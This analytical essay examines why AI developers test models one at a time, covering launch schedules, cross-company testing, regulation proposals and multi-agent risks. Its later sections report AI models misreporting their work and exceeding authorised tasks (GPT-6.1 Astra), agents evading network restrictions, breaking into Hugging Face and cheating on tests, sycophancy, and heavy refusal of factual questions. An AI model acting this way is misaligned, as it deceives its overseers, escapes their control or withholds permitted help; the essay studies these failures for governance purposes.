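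A European case is closer to the situation of AI developers because it concerned technical cooperation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and assured one another that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including work on a standard filler neck for the tanks.

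These cases suggest that two AI developers could probably test their agents together and publish the results if they didn't share prices or commercial plans. An agreement that neither would release its model until both had passed the test would be riskier, because it could deprive customers of a product. The risk of jointly testing unreleased models would fall between these two, because the test would reveal what each company was about to launch, and perhaps when. An independent tester could reduce this problem by receiving both models and giving each company only the results it needed.

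### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Competitors can test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each company ran some of its own safety tests on the other's released models and published its results in August. Both relaxed some of their external safeguards so that the tests could run. Goemans and colleagues cite this exchange as an example of how developers could cooperate to learn more about what models can do.

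Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 and o4-mini, the two reasoning models, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more with harmful requests from simulated users, including some about drugs and biological weapons. Every model from both companies except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

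In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when these conflicted with a user's, but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. When tested on factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

Each company learned something about its own models from tests it had not designed, which is useful because a developer testing alone may repeatedly overlook the same problem. But both companies cautioned against treating the results as an exact comparison, because each knew its own models better and had different access to them. The models were also already on the market, so nobody had to decide whether to release them. If Anthropic wanted GPT-4.1 to refuse more harmful requests, it had to rely on OpenAI to retrain the model.

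In the exchange, each company assessed the other's models individually. Neither set out to learn what would happen if a customer's Claude agent had to negotiate, share a task or compete with someone else's GPT agent. Models from the two companies did interact, because Anthropic used an automated auditor built on Claude to hold conversations with OpenAI's models, but the auditor was there to examine those models.

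### Why control does not require testing models singly

The exchange partly fits the control explanation, because it produced information without giving either company any say over the other's launches. But it also shows that a developer can test a model it does not control. The control explanation therefore needs to distinguish a company's release decisions, which can only be about its own models, from the evidence it uses to make them, which can include tests of other companies' models.

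In the earlier example, a buying agent and a selling agent ran up an $8 million bill for parts. The buying agent's developer could not have changed how the selling agent set its prices. But it could have bought access to the selling agent, or built a simple imitation, and let the two trade in a simulated market. Once it saw the orders grow, it could have limited total spending without the other developer's help.

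Car manufacturers do something similar when they design a car to survive a collision with other makes. They cannot redesign the other vehicles, but they can study them and strengthen their own. The comparison is imperfect because a car's weight and shape change little after it is sold, while an AI company may change its model the following week. Tests of two agents would therefore need repeating more often, which is a good reason to run fewer of them, though not to skip them entirely.

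Lack of control is an even weaker reason for a company to test its own models separately. Reid and colleagues use "singular governance" for a system in which one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system. A developer running a hundred copies of its model on its own computers is in this position. It holds all the weights and logs, and neither competition law nor the need for anyone's permission prevents it from testing the copies together. If it tests only one copy, the reason must be something else, such as cost, a lack of good tests, or a belief that interaction between the copies adds little danger.

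The control explanation therefore explains fairly well why a developer rarely assesses a competitor's unreleased model and why its assessments don't extend beyond the company. It does not explain why each assessment within the company covers one model. OpenAI's framework allows for a wider assessment because it covers agentic systems and internal deployments, and Control Room acts on whole jobs.

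### Whether team structure also matters

One possible reason is that developers organise safety work the same way they organise model building. In 1968 the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that organisations tend to design systems whose structure copies their own lines of communication, an idea now called Conway's law. If two teams build two parts of a program and seldom talk, the parts will probably have a simple connection, because a complicated one would need more discussion.

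Management researchers study a related idea, the "mirroring hypothesis", which predicts that people work more closely together when the technical parts of their work depend more on one another. Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin reviewed 142 empirical studies of it in *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (2016) and found that mirroring was common within companies and across industries, but not universal. Open collaborative projects, most of them in software, often did not fit the pattern, since people who had never met could work on closely connected parts of a program.

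A study by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) shows how this structure can affect what a company notices. They examined makers of the machines that align patterns on silicon wafers for computer chips. When Canon introduced a new machine, engineers at its established competitor Kasper inspected it and concluded it was a copy of their own. The parts were similar, but Canon had changed how they worked together, which let its machine position the wafer much more accurately. Kasper's engineers knew the parts well but missed this change.

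An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose one team trains a model, another tests it for dangerous capabilities, and a third builds the software that agents use to exchange messages. The testing team would naturally report on the model it received. A problem that appeared only when many agents used the messaging software might not appear in any team's report. If the company then launched a second model with its own training and testing teams, it would get a second report of the same kind.

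This is an inference from other industries, because the studies Colfer and Baldwin reviewed came before today's frontier AI companies. OpenAI's arrangements fit it but are weak evidence for it. According to Raj, the company stops research jobs through one system and released models through others, which could reflect a division between research and product staff. But OpenAI also gives a technical reason, saying that its research work is decentralised and changes often, while its product systems were already more centralised. Its Safety Advisory Group draws members from different parts of the company, which should help it notice problems that cross team boundaries.

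A reorganisation would provide better evidence. If a developer gave one team responsibility for all its interacting agents, and that team began to assess them together although the models and the law had not changed, team structure would probably be part of the reason the developer had assessed them separately. The evidence would be weaker if the company had created the team because of an incident, since the incident could also have led to the joint assessments.

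Colfer and Baldwin also suggest that companies in fast-changing industries often do better when they understand technologies they don't make themselves. A carmaker that buys its brakes from a supplier may still employ engineers who understand brakes. An AI developer could likewise employ people to study customers' scaffolds and competitors' agents, even though it can change neither.

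## How product launches set the schedule

Limits on control help to explain whose models a developer tests, but not when it tests them. According to the commercial explanation, product launches determine the timing. Developers name, price, rank and announce models separately, so staff test whichever model is about to go on sale and write its safety report for the announcement.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November 2026 and published their system card the same day. The launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has sections on professional work, cybersecurity, safety and prices. Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Sol costs a quarter of that (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI also claimed that the new Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less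 than a third of the cost. Customers choosing between models need figures like these for each one, and they now get safety results in the same form.

Safety results can also help to sell a model. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, calls the model the "most intelligent and aligned model in the world" in its title. In its material for business customers, OpenAI reported results from an internal test of computer use, which included tasks where a model might delete data or expose confidential information. In that test, Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

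According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, however, AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target gets from someone else) without authorisation. Both results could be accurate, because the tests used different tasks, but a company writing for customers has an obvious reason to lead with the more favourable one.

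The scope of system cards fits the commercial explanation quite well. The GPT-6.2 card covers two models, and Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers one model under two names, so each card matches a launch more closely than it matches a model. However, a launch without a new model may not get its own card. OpenAI's dots agents, for example, did not get one.

### Seven weeks in the lead

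Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's 2026 count of how long each model held the highest score. GPT-4 led for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4's, at just over three months.

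Globaia, which publishes charts of Epoch's data, counts only 12 times that the lead passed from one company to another. If both counts are right, companies sometimes beat their own leading models. The index also misses launches that did not set a record, so it understates how often companies release models.

The EU's Code of Practice says that testers need enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most systemic risks and testing methods. That is four weeks, or more than half the time a model typically stays at the top of Epoch's index.

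Suppose a company finishes training a model that, if released immediately, would lead for seven weeks before a competitor releases a better one on a fixed date. Four weeks of testing would cut that lead to three weeks. But if the competitor also had to spend an extra four weeks on tests, its model would arrive four weeks later and the first company would still lead for seven weeks. A minimum testing period that applies to everyone therefore shortens a company's lead less than one it adopts alone.

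The example exaggerates what developers usually lose by testing. They can test snapshots before training finishes, and several teams can work at once, so each kind of test can take 20 days without adding 20 days of delay. The highest score is also only one way to win customers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra partly by saying it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on professional work "at a fraction of the cost".

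Frequent launches weaken another of the Code's safeguards. Providers must normally update their reports on their most capable models every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. But they can skip the update for a model that is no longer among their most capable, or if they will release a more capable one within a month. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026. At that pace, a company will often have replaced a model before its six-month update is due.

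### How much time testers get

The clearest accounts of launch dates shortening safety tests concern OpenAI. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that the company had fitted its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

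The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had shortened safety testing further. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises the change as a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester told the newspaper that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less."

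OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation plausibly explains part of the change. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and developers can often reuse one model's tests on the next. But it takes time to discover capabilities in a new model that nobody has thought to test for. According to the *Financial Times*, one person who tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. Automated tests would help find such capabilities only if someone had already included the right task.

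Neither report gives a full record of OpenAI's testing, and both rely largely on unnamed sources, but they do show that some testers thought the schedule was too short. Both cover the period before the Code existed and before California's SB 53 took effect.

GPT-6 Astra had longer. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026, 19 working days after warning that it might be "Critical" for cybersecurity. That is almost exactly the interval in the Code's example, although OpenAI also spent some of it on safeguards. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that rating, so Astra is weak evidence of how long OpenAI spends on an ordinary update.

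### Missing cards, late cards and quiet updates

If launches determine when developers assess models, the most revealing cases are those where it was unclear whether a launch had happened, or whether it was important enough to need a report. Three such cases occurred within about five weeks in spring 2025.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI published some safety results the following month, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Heidecke argued that GPT-4.1 raised different safety issues from a frontier model because it was no more intelligent than o3 and did not introduce new ways of interacting with a model.

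This case counts against the simplest version of the commercial explanation, because GPT-4.1 had a name, a price and an announcement but no system card. OpenAI's stated reason for omitting the card was about capability, which fits the risk explanation better. But Anthropic's tests of GPT-4.1 that summer showed that capability was a poor guide to how the model behaved, since a less capable model can still have worse safety training.

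Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later. By then anyone could use the model free of charge. Google had said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish a card when it made the model generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international commitment to be open about its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

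Users could get the same harmful answer from Gemini while it was labeled "experimental" as they could after the official launch. If Google had timed the model card by the public's exposure to risk, the card would have been due when the public got access to the model. Google may well have tested the model before then. The delay shows only that it did not tie publication of the results to public access.

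The rules now leave less room for such delays. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. Under the Code, providers must normally send the EU's AI Office a report by the time they put a model on the market. A provider acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. Google's model card came out 16 business days after release, but it was a public document rather than a report to a regulator, and the Code did not yet exist.

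The third case was an update to a model already in use. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and three days later OpenAI began to withdraw it. OpenAI later said that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check.

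OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, and the company decided to go ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was not numerical.

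OpenAI had a warning before the release but gave more weight to the favourable results, so more time would not necessarily have prevented this mistake. But the lack of a new name probably contributed, because the company expected a minor change and prepared for one.

Under the Code, if a deliberate change to a model seriously weakens the provider's earlier case that its risks are acceptable, the provider must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. This rule could cover updates like GPT-4o's, since a change in the model's tendencies can be enough. But the provider has to recognise that the change is serious, and OpenAI did not expect the new behaviour. Flattery might also fall outside the Code's systemic risks unless it contributed to something larger, such as wide-scale manipulation.

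The main launches of 2026 went more smoothly, with reports available when the models went on sale. The announcement of GPT-6 Astra linked to its model card, and OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on launch day. Some minor models may not have received cards.

Launches have meanwhile become harder to date. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses so that those businesses could fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic had taken a similar approach with Mythos. It withheld the model from general release in April 2026 because the model was good at finding software flaws, then released a derivative under tighter restrictions in June, according to *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. A company that releases a model in stages can learn from the first users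 before it admits more, but it also has to decide whether each new stage needs another assessment. Google faced much the same decision with its "experimental" release.

### OpenAI's refusal to launch GPT-6.1 Astra

Tying safety work to launches also has an advantage. Someone has to approve the release, and a bad test result can persuade that person to refuse. If there were no decision to make, staff might file the result without acting on it.

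On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had been releasing models quickly. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, and had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

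*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurate about what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

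Despite these faults, GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy", according to Mint, meaning it was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Tests of capability alone would have favoured the new model, but OpenAI also had to balance its persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. An agent that keeps trying is more useful when a software bug is in its way, but less safe when it lacks permission to continue.

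The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's launch process can block a model's release, even amid intense competition. It is weaker evidence that safety outweighed commercial interests, because the two partly aligned. Businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it lost less by withholding an upgrade than it would have by withholding its only leading model.

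OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after it confirmed the decision, close to the seven weeks that a model typically spends at the top of Epoch's index. Bloomberg notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. It is unclear whether the new model is a repaired version of GPT-6.1 Astra or was trained separately.

### What stayed in use

OpenAI's decision kept GPT-6.1 Astra out of ChatGPT and Codex but did not necessarily end the model's use inside the company. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, described the decision as a cancellation, while Mint called it a pause in its headline. Either way, OpenAI still had the weights, and its staff could have continued to study the model, use it for research or train it further.

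Jain's statement, which Veja reports, suggests that OpenAI applied different standards to internal use and release to users. She said that the company wanted development to be safe both internally and when it made models available to users, but that it set an extremely high bar for release. A lower bar for internal use can be reasonable because a company's own researchers know that a model is experimental and can watch it more closely than a customer could. But an agent that exceeds its authority may do more damage inside an AI developer, where it might have access to research code or other models.

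A week earlier, OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models after an incident involving internal use of this kind. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so refusing to launch that model would not have prevented the incident, and a rule that required testing only before release would not have covered the model that caused it.

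A model that never launches also has less of a public record. Most of what outsiders know about the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra comes from press reports and a few remarks by Jain, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra has a full system card, including a section on internal deployment. If developers publish detailed results mainly for models they release, the public will learn most about the models that passed. Yet the results for a model that failed might be more useful to other developers trying to avoid the same faults.

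By November, staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic feared that they might not be able to release their newest models safely. Axios reported that the companies were discussing whether to keep their most capable models for internal use or offer them only for certain purposes, such as scientific research, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk in *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

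If developers used their best models only internally, launches would become a much worse guide to when a full assessment was needed. A company could delay a release indefinitely while relying on the model every day, and no customer would be waiting for a system card. SB 53's rules on internal use would still apply, but the company would not have to publish a release report.

Anthropic has since adopted a waiting period that begins when a model's training ends. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei also called for stronger requirements to assess the risks of models that companies use internally.

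The 14-day wait is half the length of the Code's 20 business days and does not guarantee a thorough test, but it applies whether or not Anthropic ever sells the model. The company also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said the delay would be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

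## The case that the model is the wrong unit

Anthropic's 14-day wait starts when training ends, which separates some safety work from the launch date, but the unit of assessment is still the model. Critics of single-model assessment disagree about where to start instead. Some would start from the setting in which people use a model, and others from the company that built it, the way AI agents interact, or managers' decisions.

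### Safety depends on how people use a model

In March 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say that a project is due today and link to the details, and an honest manager could send the same words. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the criminal has no reason to show the model. To be sure of not helping with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary work emails.

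Narayanan and Kapoor think much other misuse works the same way. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask about general laboratory techniques. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on social media finding that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. Even a model that never produced a falsehood could therefore be used in a disinformation campaign.

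They allow exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. At first they also listed sexual images of people who had not consented, but they withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person in a picture agreed to it. Without that context, a developer can still build a cruder safeguard into the model by making it refuse all nude images. Honest users lose much less from that than they would if the model refused to write any emails.

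Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They would still have testers attack models before release, but mainly to warn defenders about what criminals will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead this testing because a developer has a reason not to do it well. A developer that builds the best possible hacking tool around its own model may learn that the model helps hackers and that it cannot prevent this. The developer would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

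Part of the argument is out of date, because the phishing example assumes a model that writes one piece of text with no other context. An agent that carries out a whole attack, as GPT-6 Astra did on AISI's test network, has much more context and so more grounds for refusing. But an attacker can still hide the purpose by dividing the work between separate conversations or models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the only way to be sure a model won't help a bioterrorist is for it to refuse all bioengineering questions. They used this example to show how little safety a developer can build into a model. Anthropic's handling of biology requests in Fable 5 came close to such a blanket refusal, but its planned exception for selected biologists depends on knowing who is asking, and a model usually lacks that kind of context.

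In May 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that the essay made important points but went too far. He argued that some safety measures work best in the model, while others belong in the system around it or in the conditions of its use. He thought that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out either do not help.

Two cases from 2025 support him. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o to stop its flattery, but Character.AI could have added age checks without changing the model's weights.

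The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept some safeguards in the model. They also limit their claim mostly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. Their criticism therefore applies better to tests of whether a model will help a criminal than to tests of whether it deceives its own developer.

McDermid and colleagues try to connect traditional safety engineering with the safety work of frontier AI developers. Safety engineers traditionally work "downstream", on a particular product in a particular setting. They start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate, and trace it back to faults that could cause it, such as a sticking valve. They then write a safety case for that use. Frontier AI developers work "upstream", asking what a model can do in general.

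Safety-critical industries may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, while in tests of AI models, jailbreaks have succeeded in tens of percent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues say that whether such a jailbreak rate is acceptable depends on how people use the model.

One proposal is that developers' tests should identify general ways in which a model goes wrong, and that engineers should then work out what each would mean for their own product. For example, a model may be used in conditions unlike those in its training data. An engineer preparing a self-driving car to move from France to Germany would then ask whether any road signs differ, whether signs that look the same mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance.

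Regulators would divide the work in a similar way. A maritime authority would judge an AI system that plans voyages. A national AI regulator would tell that authority what was known about the underlying model, and would watch for dangers that cross industries, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once.

This arrangement would keep model tests but stop treating them as the final verdict. Its main difficulty is the amount of work. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that engineers do most of this analysis by hand and would have to automate it to keep up with the number of AI products and the speed at which they change. They also call their link between the two kinds of analysis speculative for now.

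### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, whatever models they have. They accept much of the premise that safety depends on context, but reject the conclusion that lawmakers should regulate each use of AI. They argue that rules about models miss three kinds of risk.

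Some risks do not come from a model's features, so testing a developer's models would not reveal them. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. A developer might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such failures.

Other risks come from many small models working together. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel should count as less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. Their concern would cover a hundred copies of a 20-billion-parameter model, which would fall below every compute threshold.

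The remaining kind arises when a company uses a powerful model internally, for example to make money on financial markets. The danger depends partly on the staff, strategies and other software involved. In another of their examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. Each might seem acceptable tested alone, but the agent could be dangerous if it had access to the weaker model.

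These are good objections to a law that covers only the properties of models. They are weaker against current laws, in which models trigger obligations that go beyond those properties. The EU requires providers to protect their physical infrastructure, and California's SB 53 covers internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such mixtures a sensible intermediate step.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates many financial firms according to features of the firm, such as its size, because a failure inside a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Drug law, by contrast, applies mainly to individual medicines. A medicine takes years to develop, and once it is on the market, the manufacturer can do little to make it suddenly more dangerous. They think a widely used AI system is more like a banking service, because attackers keep finding new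 jailbreaks and prompt injections and the developer has to keep responding.

The comparison works for models that run on the developer's own servers. A model with public weights is closer to the medicine, because its developer can no longer monitor or fix the copies. For these models, thorough testing before release matters more than anything the developer does later.

Regulating the company would also avoid having to decide what counts as a new model. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's plan, a developer might report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities or tendencies in any of its models. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new training method. OpenAI might still not have reported its GPT-4o update in advance, but the next regular report would have covered the model whether or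 not OpenAI thought the update was important.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, that the law should apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes than a compute threshold because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

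A company could try to avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

They find it harder to answer the objection that a small developer might build something cheap and dangerous. At 2023 prices, a company could train ten leading models in a year for $50 million each and reach only half the $1 billion trigger. A company that modified someone else's public model might spend far less. Public models are now not far behind the leading ones, so a dangerous model built this way is no longer a remote possibility.

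Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous models from behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and worry that strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty. They maintain that the largest developers would still need special rules because those developers would encounter new dangers first.

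Other triggers would cover some of the small developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists several, including a model's results on tests of dangerous skills and its number of commercial users. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside assessments of AI companies' safety practices, defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A strong model from a small company would qualify, but someone would have to test it to find out. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if dangerous test results triggered the law, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

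The other main objection is that a regulator would need to test models anyway. A company can have careful managers, good security and honest reports and still train a model that deceives people. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say a law about companies would have to deal with many of the same questions as a law about models. But they reject the idea that a model's properties should determine who has duties and when.

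### Interactions between agents

An assessment of one company would cover the agents it runs together, but not their interactions with outside agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report published by the charity Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They exclude risks that could arise in essentially the same way from a single system, and sort the remaining failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

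Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with two versions of GPT-3.5 that had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. They trained one to pull over to the right, following American rules, and the other to pull over to the left, following Indian rules. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for versions without this training. Each model followed the rule it had learned, so either could have scored perfectly if tested alone. The researchers built the conflict into the experiment, so the result shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they would be.

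Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as what happens when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. They cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all take too much. Researchers tested 15 models in 2024, and even the most advanced kept the resource going only 54% of the time.

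Making each agent more obedient would not necessarily help. If two people want incompatible things, two agents that serve them faithfully may still end up in conflict. This is the strongest part of the argument against single-model assessment, because the conflict can arise even when neither agent has a fault that a tester could find.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adjusted their prices automatically. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by the economist Stephanie Assad and three co-authors, which found that in markets with two competing stations, profit margins rose by 28% where both had adopted the software and did not change where only one had. The economists had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices, so they may have misclassified some stations. Still, a test of the software at one station would not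 have shown the effect.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, but they think more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse. When they wrote in early 2025, groups of advanced agents were still rare outside controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Much of their evidence therefore comes from simulations with models that are now old, or from real systems much simpler than today's agents.

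The practical objection is that nobody owns an interaction between strangers' agents, and nobody can fully reproduce one while companies keep their agents' instructions and tools secret. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With n agents, the number of pairs is:

n × (n − 1) / 2

Twenty commercial agents form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. If every pair were tested, 19 of those tests would be out of date whenever one company updated its agent. These figures count each agent once, although customers may run thousands of copies with different instructions.

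Hammond and colleagues recognise parts of this problem. They doubt that a remedy will work if it requires every agent to learn the same way, because self-interested companies will develop agents independently. They also call for studies of how well simulations match real use, and their open questions include legal liability for harm that no single AI system caused.

The objection rules out testing every combination, but a developer could still test its agent against a varied sample of others, including badly behaved ones. Hammond and colleagues recommend work of this kind. Such testing would not reveal every failure, but it could reveal common ones, such as an agent that keeps buying as long as the price rises. The objection also does not apply when one company runs all the agents.

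### What managers decided

OpenAI was running all the agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In an article published that November, Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators should look first at the company's decisions and treat the agents' behaviour as a result of those decisions. They object to words such as "rogue" and "misaligned", which they think make an ordinary failure of safeguards look like a machine acting independently. They call such failures "AI model hazards".

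Their main evidence is a sequence of warnings assembled from public accounts of the incident. On 26 May an OpenAI team noticed an agent posting on a message board and using the internet without permission, but did not shut it down. A month later a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Researchers traced this to an experimental test in which agents were using an internal software store as a message board, and staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

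On 5 July another alert showed that someone or something had gained administrator control of the same software store. OpenAI added some protections and restarted the work two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were involved and shut down the research models on 23 July. On 29 July, 64 days after the first warning, it found a last version still running.

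A test of the model would not reveal any of these decisions. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* adds that some of the agents' tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. People had designed those tasks, and as Nguyen and colleagues note, OpenAI's report acknowledges that the company deliberately loosened the rules for some of the work.

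Nguyen and colleagues are writing for OpenAI's investigators, including a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warn that investigating why a model behaved as it did may help the company present the incident as new and unforeseeable. OpenAI has described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but it says in the same passage that the models were operating under reduced safeguards, so its account includes the company's part.

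The article appears to have drawn no direct reply by early December 2026. But a scientific panel set up by the United Nations General Assembly had already taken a different view in September, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel treated the agents' goals as part of the failure. It said that developers can often reduce ordinary mistakes by making a system more competent, but that greater competence can make matters worse if the system is pursuing the wrong goal, because it gets better at reaching that goal. In this case, the panel said, the agents were trying to cheat on the test, which nobody had asked them to do.

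The panel also faulted OpenAI for failures in isolating the network, handling passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and responding to the incident. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Testers can look for the goal and the ability in the model, but the company largely creates the environment.

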